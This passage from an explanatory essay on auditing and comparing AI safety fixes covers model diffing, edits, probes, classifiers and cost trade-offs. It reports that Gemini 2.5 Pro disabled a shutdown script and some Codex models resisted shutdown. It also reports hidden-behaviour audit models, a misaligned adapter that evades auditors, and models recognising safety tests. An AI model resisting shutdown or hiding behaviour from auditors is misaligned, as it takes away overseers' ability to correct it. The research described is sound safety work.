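A simpler method detects some of what remains. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text, compared the models' scores for each possible next token, and counted which tokens' scores rose most often. This worked better than comparing activations, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. On models with many planted biases, it found signs of about a third of the biases.

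In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to compare two models' answers and describe the differences. This did about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods detected that one model gave risky financial advice, but neither detected that another assumed its users were women. That assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it.

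Inspecting the model's internals might have helped, but only with tools suited to the edit. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may miss much of what an adapter adds.

The training method also affects how hard a model is to audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviors that the models did not reveal when asked. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behavior itself. The most effective auditing tools used other models to generate varied prompts.

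### Turning a steering vector into a list of edits

A steering vector acts on a whole layer, so it doesn't show which parts of the model produce the behavior. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts steering vectors into small changes to the weights of individual attention heads and neurons, the units that make up each layer.

For each unit, the method calculates a score *g*, the cosine similarity between its average output and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The strength of the edit is then

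λ = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − ρα, 0) / [ρ(1 − α)]

where ρ and α control how many units the method edits and how strongly. Suppose ρα is 0.2 and ρ(1 − α) is 0.5. A head with a score of 0.6 then gets an edit of strength 0.8, one with a score of −0.3 gets −0.2, and one with a score of 0.1 stays as it was. Each edit is a rank-1 correction that changes the unit's output only along the steering vector.

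At equal performance on other tasks, these edits outperformed the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. For safety and truthfulness, most of the edits were to a few attention heads. Shortening the reasoning required changes to many neurons across many layers.

An auditor would therefore get a short list of edits for safety and a long one for reasoning length. Steer2Edit changes weights that ordinary steering leaves alone, so the fix that is easier to trace also changes more parameters. The list shows only where the edits are, so to find out whether one of them caused a particular reply, the auditor would have to remove it and run the model again.

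### A misaligned adapter that looked harmless

A small edit can produce a behavior without resembling the pattern an auditor associates with that behavior. In 2025, researchers studied emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They subtracted the model's average activations for acceptable answers from its average activations for misaligned ones to get a "misalignment direction".

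Removing this direction from the model's activations reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction from a model fine-tuned with many larger adapters on dangerous sports advice reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. An auditor might reasonably decide to check every new fix against this direction.

The researchers then made a model broadly misaligned with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter uses one vector to calculate a number from its input, multiplies a second vector by that number, and adds the result to the activations. The second vector works much like a steering vector, so an auditor has little else to inspect. Yet the vector's cosine similarity with the misalignment direction was only 0.04. Two random vectors of the same length (5,120 numbers) would typically have a similarity of about ±0.014. The overlap was probably not chance, but it was small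 enough for an auditor to dismiss.

The adapter's vector overlapped with the misalignment direction, and removing that overlap reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the misalignment direction from the model's activations at the same layer reduced it by 76%. The vector and the direction were also more similar in their effects later in the model than they were to each other. Steering with each one separately produced changes in later layers with a cosine similarity of up to 0.42. An auditor who looked only at the adapter's parameters would miss these later effects.

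Small adapters helped the researchers understand a model that had nine of them. Two seemed to produce bad medical advice specifically, and six seemed to produce general misalignment. Steering with different subsets of the adapters supported this division. Interpreting the 336 larger adapters in another of their models would probably have been much harder.

### Ten small edits with wide effects

Knowledge editing is a good test of whether small edits have small effects, because the developer knows exactly which fact should change. The ROME method replaces a fact by making a rank-1 change to one weight matrix. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after ten such edits.

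A standard test that scores yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. Pope and colleagues then compared longer answers from the original and edited models. One language model read sample answers to related prompts and described how the two models differed. Another used this description to guess which of the two had written each new answer. The researchers kept a description only if the guesses were better than chance after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

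The edited model often went off topic into politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, which is harder to connect to the edited facts.

They applied the same method to two larger changes. In one, a Llama model had been trained on a large collection of another model's reasoning, and in the other, a different Llama model had been fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many differences passed the check, averaged over three runs.

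| Change | Persona prompts (of 135) | Prompts about people and groups (of 50) | Common misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten rank-1 fact edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

On prompts about people and groups, ten tiny edits produced more detectable differences than extensive retraining. The comparison is rough because the changes had different purposes and were made to different models. But this ranking would be hard to predict from the size of the changes.

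Editing one fact can also fail to change other facts that depend on it. If a model learns that a country has a new president, it should also change its answer about who the president's spouse is. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods and found that edited models were right about facts that followed logically from an edit only about 19% to 26% of the time.

Attempts to remove knowledge from a model tend to affect related knowledge too. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of making a model forget dangerous biology, using questions on subjects at varying distances from the target. All eight damaged related knowledge, with less damage to more distant subjects. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that a developer who checks only a prepared list of related facts can't tell what happened to the others.

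Readable instructions can have wide effects too. To check their method, Pope and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite short instructions to adopt 36 personas, one at a time. On average, they found a difference in 34.6 of the 35 groups of prompts that had nothing to do with the persona. Fix A is narrower than a persona, which is meant to affect many answers. But nobody can tell from reading fix A how far its effects will spread.

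This kind of audit is fairly cheap. Proposing and checking one difference cost about nine cents, so the 200 differences in each row of the table would cost about $18. The audit would work on both fixes, since it requires only their answers. But it covers typical answers and could easily miss rare failures.

Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a method for making rare failures easier to find. The method measures how much a change to the model raised or lowered the score of each possible next token, then amplifies that difference as the model generates text. Suppose a fix raises the chance of a harmful continuation from one in a million to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. Applying the same change again raises it to about one in 100, which is common enough for a modest test to catch.

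### Undoing the edit

If a developer has kept the original model, a large edit is about as easy to undo as a small one. The developer can delete an instruction, turn off a steering vector, or reload the old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Reloading the old weights also removes the update's improvements.

An edit's size matters more when an auditor has only the edited model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025) tried to undo rank-1 fact edits without the original weights or information about the edit. They split the edited weight matrix into rank-1 components and removed the strongest ones, which were likely to include the edit.

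At best, this method restored the original answer for 94% of edits in the older GPT2-XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. It removed the new fact more often than it restored the old one. In Llama 3, only about 6% of the edits remained. In a separate experiment, models trained to name the new answer from the edited weights alone did so with up to 99% accuracy.

These results are good evidence that small edits can be easier to audit. The method depends on a few strong patterns containing most of the edit, which is less likely for a full fine-tune. But the company has its original assistant, so these results give it no reason to prefer fix A to fix B.

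### When more parts make an audit easier

A pipeline with good records can be easier to audit than a single change to the weights. If fix B's software saves each draft, the classifier's score and any rewritten version, the company can see whether the classifier or the rewriting step let each of the 40 failures through. It can also change the classifier's cut-off without touching the adapter. A full fine-tune that failed in the same 40 conversations would provide no such breakdown.

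Fix A wouldn't either, since all 40 conversations included the same instruction. The company could delete one phrase at a time and repeat the test, as xAI did with Grok's prompt. That takes more work than reading a log, but it is manageable with 40 tokens.

The log shows where fix B failed but not why. If the classifier gives a bad draft a low score, the reason lies somewhere in its 100 million weights. Logs can also be wrong. Bhowmik's early code, for example, could record unchecked messages as harmless. A pipeline's advantage therefore depends on someone testing the logs and on each part doing a job narrow enough to check.

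Some parts can be ordinary code, which people can inspect, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A programmer can read all of a ten-line script that looks up cited studies and predict what it will do with almost any reply. If the company combined fix A with this script, it would have another component to maintain but would no longer have to rely on the model's weights to recognize an invented study.

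## Running costs and a default rule for ties

A ten-line script that looks up cited studies takes almost no computation to run. Fix B takes more, because it checks every reply and rewrites some. The fix with less inference overhead might seem sturdier, or the one that does more work on each reply might seem more likely to handle hard cases. Monitors, the programs that check a model's inputs or outputs for trouble, can help test these ideas, because researchers have compared monitors that use little computation with ones that use a lot on the same tests.

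### Cheap monitors that kept up

Few monitors need less computation than a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned number, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total is high enough. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-weight Gemma model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

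In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used artificial conversations for training and six datasets from other sources for testing. The best probes ranked conversations about as well overall as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But when each monitor could wrongly flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. On another safety test, in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 5,377 parameters beat three general-purpose language models used as monitors.

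The gap between a model's scores for two possible answers takes even less compute to use as a signal, because the model computes those scores anyway. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, studied cases where a model gave the answer that a user's hint or an inserted instruction pointed to. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have given that answer without the hint or instruction. Given one case of each kind, the gap alone ranked them correctly 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and specially trained adapters did so 96% to 98% of the time. The gap worked less well on harder cases, where lightly rewording the prompt changed what the model did.

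Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example from a commercial product. These filters stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first generation added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system of that type with three later designs by asking people to look for serious weaknesses in each.

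| Design | Overhead (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for messages, another for replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screens everything, larger one checks what it flags | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe screens everything, probe and larger classifier judge what it flags | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

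The design with the lowest overhead also had the lowest rate of weaknesses per attempt, but this is weak evidence because it is based on only one weakness. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the rates of all the other designs. The designs also protected different Claude models. Still, cutting the overhead by more than 95% did no visible harm.

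Most of the savings follow from how much compute the first check uses and how often it passes an exchange to the larger classifier. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small classifier uses about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so that design uses 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the last design uses about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. Anthropic measured the same reduction.

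But the cheapest design isn't the simplest. It has two components, two cut-offs and a formula for combining two scores, while the single classifier that reads everything costs about 40 times as much to run. The extra component helped because the probe and the larger classifier made more independent errors than two ordinary classifiers did, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. Part of the saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which by itself cut costs to a third. If better engineering can reduce a safeguard's overhead that much, overhead is a poor guide to robustness.

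### Cheap monitors that failed

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that one probe can fail completely where another that also takes very little compute does well. Their monitors had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones too, some with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The table's last column shows the average error over nine test sets, with the most weight given to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

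| Monitor | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Probe that learns which tokens matter | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| The same, scoring ten tokens at a time | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The plain probe averages its score over the whole prompt, which dilutes a signal from only a few tokens. The third probe keeps the highest score from any ten tokens in a row. It costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model, yet it missed far fewer of the long prompts than Flash-Lite did.

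Running costs also exclude the work of finding that probe. The researchers tried many designs, had an AI system search for others, and trained each one from 100 random starting points. As with Anthropic's filters, a combination seemed to work best. Using the probe for clear cases and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

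Training data can matter as much as design. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on one collection of harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collection, but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so the probes had probably learned to detect wording rather than harm. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent like baking bread, the probes still flagged most of the altered requests.

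McKenzie and colleagues guarded against this by removing, before training, conversations that a word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words. This may partly explain why their probes held up better on unfamiliar data, though the two studies also differed in task and probe design.

### Paying for more thought

A developer can also use computation to let the model reason before it answers. In one template from *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the model receives a set of safety policies and has to work out which ones apply, citing the relevant passages in its reasoning. It must then choose between refusing, helping fully and helping within limits, and show the user only the answer.

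Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found early evidence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that extra reasoning helps models resist attacks. They gave two o1 models more time to reason, with no extra safety training for the tasks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as the computation grew, but there were important exceptions. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that models refused more harmful requests when they reasoned longer, though they still answered some.

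The closest evidence to the running example comes from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with correct answers, then asked again with a wrong answer suggested either by the user or by "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often the models switched to the suggested answer on questions they had first answered correctly.

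| Model | User suggests: direct answer | User suggests: reasoning first | Professor suggests: direct answer | Professor suggests: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

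Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five models, often by more than half, and increased it in the sixth. These are old models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. As a side effect, models that still gave in after reasoning sometimes defended the wrong answer with faulty calculations or invented facts. This could make the failure more convincing to a user, and a simple count of failures would not capture it.

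Other results are less encouraging. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four open models with and without reasoning on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way. No model improved on both kinds. With reasoning, three models tended to comply more often with both, and the fourth tended to refuse more often. A probe on a model's activations at the very start of its reasoning could usually predict whether the model would refuse.

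More reasoning can even do harm. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that it made smaller open models more robust, but found that it made them less robust when attackers could read the reasoning. Sometimes a small change also works better than a costly one. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that briefly steering a model near the start of its reasoning led to the lowest rate of successful attacks among the defenses compared and added little delay.

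A developer can infer almost nothing about a fix's robustness from how much computation it uses. The choice depends more on the resources available. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) suggests asking a language model when computation is plentiful, using activations when there is a lot of training data, and falling back on an ordinary probe when computation is scarce for both training and use.

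### Money, delay and the off switch

Extra computation still counts against a fix. Suppose the company's assistant has eight billion weights and a typical conversation has 2,000 tokens. Fix A's 40 tokens add at most 2% to the computation, and much less if the software stores the result of processing them. Fix B's classifier has 100 million weights, so reading the drafts takes about 1.25% as much computation as writing them. If it flags 5% of drafts, rewriting those adds at least another 5%. Fix B is practical to run on these assumptions, as were the four stacked defenses in *The Price of Safety*, which used 4.5% more tokens. Other safeguards need much more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors its Astra models for misalignment whenever they use tools and has acknowledged that this takes significant computing power.

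Delay can be the bigger nuisance. Fix B's classifier checks complete drafts, so users can't read a reply as the assistant writes it. At 50 tokens a second, they would wait six seconds to see any of a 300-token reply. Anthropic's newer filters avoid this by checking the text while Claude produces it.

Delay itself can be dangerous for a machine that acts in the physical world. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models as navigating agents on 36 hard tasks in which the surroundings kept changing while the agent reasoned. Several models made more progress per decision when they reasoned longer. But an agent could make better decisions and collide less often while moving, yet still be less safe overall because it spent longer exposed to danger while deciding.

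An expensive safeguard is also more likely to stay switched off. Cunningham and colleagues say that the first Constitutional Classifiers' overhead and refusals limited how widely Anthropic could deploy them. Suppose fix B fails 2% of the time and fix A fails 4% of the time, but the company turns B off when traffic is heavy. Without a fix, the assistant fails 30% of the time. If *s* is the share of conversations in which B is off, its overall failure rate is 2% + 28% × *s*. This matches fix A's 4% when *s* is about 7%, the equivalent of turning B off for 26 days a year.

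### Method minimalism

The published position closest to a default for simplicity is "method minimalism", which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, steering, using a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and to add complexity only after those have failed.

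Its main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving math problems on a computer and learned that the system would shut it down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning instead of examining its activations. The reasoning suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

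A 40-token instruction might have a similar effect on the company's assistant. But the team notes in a footnote that another organization, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The explanation for Gemini may well be right, but the simple fix did not always work on other models.

The team admits that researchers, themselves included, are drawn to "fancy" techniques. They once expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to generalize better because people could interpret them, but they report that this was mostly false. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing safety tests, a steering vector made from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as autoencoders, despite the years of work behind them. With the vector, the measured rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8%, so the simple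 method exposed a problem that the ordinary test had missed.

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, criticizes the wider program behind this advice, in which researchers judge their work by progress on practical tasks. Improving a score is a different goal from understanding a model, and yogesh worries that researchers will pursue the first at the expense of the second. Research on a model's internals takes extra effort but has to compete with methods that skip it, so the projects that survive are the ones that improve the score. Other critics have argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses.

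Both criticisms concern how to do research, but the first also applies to fixes. An engineer who stops as soon as fix A reaches 4% may never find out why the assistant gives in, and so may not anticipate the next failure.

Minimalism is also advice about where to start, whereas the company is deciding which of two existing fixes to deploy. The reason to start with quick methods is that researchers learn more per hour from them. If the company had followed this advice, it would have tested fix A first and might never have built fix B. Now that B exists, the months spent on it can't be recovered whichever fix the company deploys, so they shouldn't count for or against it. The team also describes its principle as "using the simplest thing that works", and a tie on one test doesn't show whether fix A works well enough.

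### Looking for something to remove

Before choosing between two additions, the company should check whether it could solve the problem by removing something, an option people tend to overlook. In one experiment that Gabrielle Adams and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure so that it could hold a brick above a toy figure. A single block at one corner held up the roof. Participants could earn a dollar, minus ten cents for every piece they added, so the cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the layer below. Only 41% of participants did this, but the share rose to 61% when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free.

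They could have worked out most of what was in the reminder themselves, which suggests that many had overlooked the option rather than rejected it. In other experiments, people missed subtractive solutions more often when they had to keep track of a second task, a situation familiar to engineers dealing with an urgent fault.

AI developers have sometimes traced a problem to an instruction they had added themselves, as xAI did with Grok. If the company's own system prompt tells the assistant to be agreeable, deleting that line might help as much as adding fix A. The company can also test fix B without each of its parts to see which can be removed. This testing matters because an engineer who dropped one of Kutasov and colleagues' two revision steps at random might have lost nearly all of the benefit.

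### Working out the choice

If nothing can go, the company can compare the fixes by their expected cost, which is the cost of running a fix plus the chance of a failure times the cost of that failure. Suppose that fix A costs 1 unit per conversation, including maintenance, and fix B costs 5. If the failure probabilities in real use are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, and a failure costs *L*, fix A is better as long as

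1 + *p*<sub>A</sub>*L* < 5 + *p*<sub>B</sub>*L*, or *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> < 4/*L*

If a failure costs 200 units, fix A is better as long as its failure probability exceeds fix B's by less than 2 percentage points. If a failure costs 20 units, that margin is 20 points.

| Cost of a failure | Fix A is better if it fails more often by less than | Does the 1,000-conversation test settle it? |
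|---|---|---|
| 20 (a poor film recommendation) | 20 points | Yes |
| 200 (a wrong fact in a school essay) | 2 points | Yes, for familiar conversations |
| 2,000 (a wrong drug dose) | 0.2 points | No |

The last column follows from the original test's margin of error for the difference between the fixes, about 0.9 to 1.75 points. That is precise enough for a margin of 2 points but far too imprecise for a margin of 0.2 points, which would take about 74,000 conversations per fix.

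If the company expects the two fixes to fail equally often in real use, it should by default choose the cheaper one, whatever a failure costs. The simpler fix is the default choice here because it is cheaper, but a complicated fix would be if it cost less to run and maintain. The company should also add serious side effects to the total, multiplying their probability by their cost.

However, the company knows more than the tied test result. Suppose the two fixes fail equally often except when users argue their point, when fix A fails 24 percentage points more often than fix B, like the gap between two of Shapira and colleagues' fixes. If each failure costs 200, fix B becomes the better choice once users argue in more than about 8% of conversations, because at 8.3% fix A's overall failure rate is 2 points higher.

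### When another test is worth it

More testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision and its expected gain exceeds its cost. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the fixes are equally good in real use and a 20% chance that fix A fails 6 points more often. The expected difference is 1.2 points, below the 2-point margin, so without further evidence the company should deploy fix A.

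If a test revealed the 6-point gap, the company would switch to fix B, which would reduce the cost of failures by 12 units per conversation (6% of 200) but cost 4 more to run, for a net gain of 8. There is a 20% chance of this, so the test is worth an average of 1.6 units per future conversation. A test with 1,000 new conversations per fix, at 100 units each to run and grade, costs 200,000 units. It pays for itself if the assistant will have more than 125,000 future conversations. The company should run the test for an assistant that has a million conversations a month, but probably not for a small internal tool.

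The new conversations should differ from the old ones, because another thousand of the same kind would mostly confirm the tie.

### When to deploy both

Using both fixes in every conversation costs 6 units, 5 more than fix A alone. Since each failure costs 200 units, the combination is worth the extra cost only if it lowers the failure rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, from 4% to below 1.5%. The company can make a first estimate from its existing results by assuming that the combination fails only in conversations where both fixes fail when used separately. Fewer than 15 of each fix's 40 failures would then have to be in the same conversations. With 30 shared failures, the combination would still fail 3% of the time, which is too often to justify the cost. The company would have to test the combination before relying on this estimate, because fix A changes the drafts that fix B's classifier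 reads, and two fixes against giving in might make the assistant too stubborn.

A cheaper option, structured like Anthropic's filters, is for the company to use fix A everywhere and add fix B only in the tenth of conversations that a cheap signal marks as risky. That costs about 1.5 units, so the addition needs to prevent only one failure in 400 conversations to justify its cost. The company could also choose the fix by subject, using fix A for films and fix B for medicine.

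### When the choice can be reversed

If the company can easily switch from one fix to the other, it can treat the first choice as a trial. Suppose it deploys fix A, keeps fix B ready, and would notice a 6-point gap within 10,000 conversations. If fix A is worse, the mistake costs 80,000 units, but if it is as good, the company saves 4 million units in a month with a million conversations. On these figures, the company should try fix A first unless it is almost certain that fix B is better.

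The trial depends on someone grading a sample of real conversations, because users rarely complain when told they are right. Unlike a test before release, the trial also puts those users at risk. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a wrong fact about the Great Wall. But deleting fix A doesn't undo a harmful dose someone has already taken, so for medical questions the company should test first or start with both fixes and remove one later. The same caution applies if it plans to publish the model's weights, since it can't recall copies others have downloaded.
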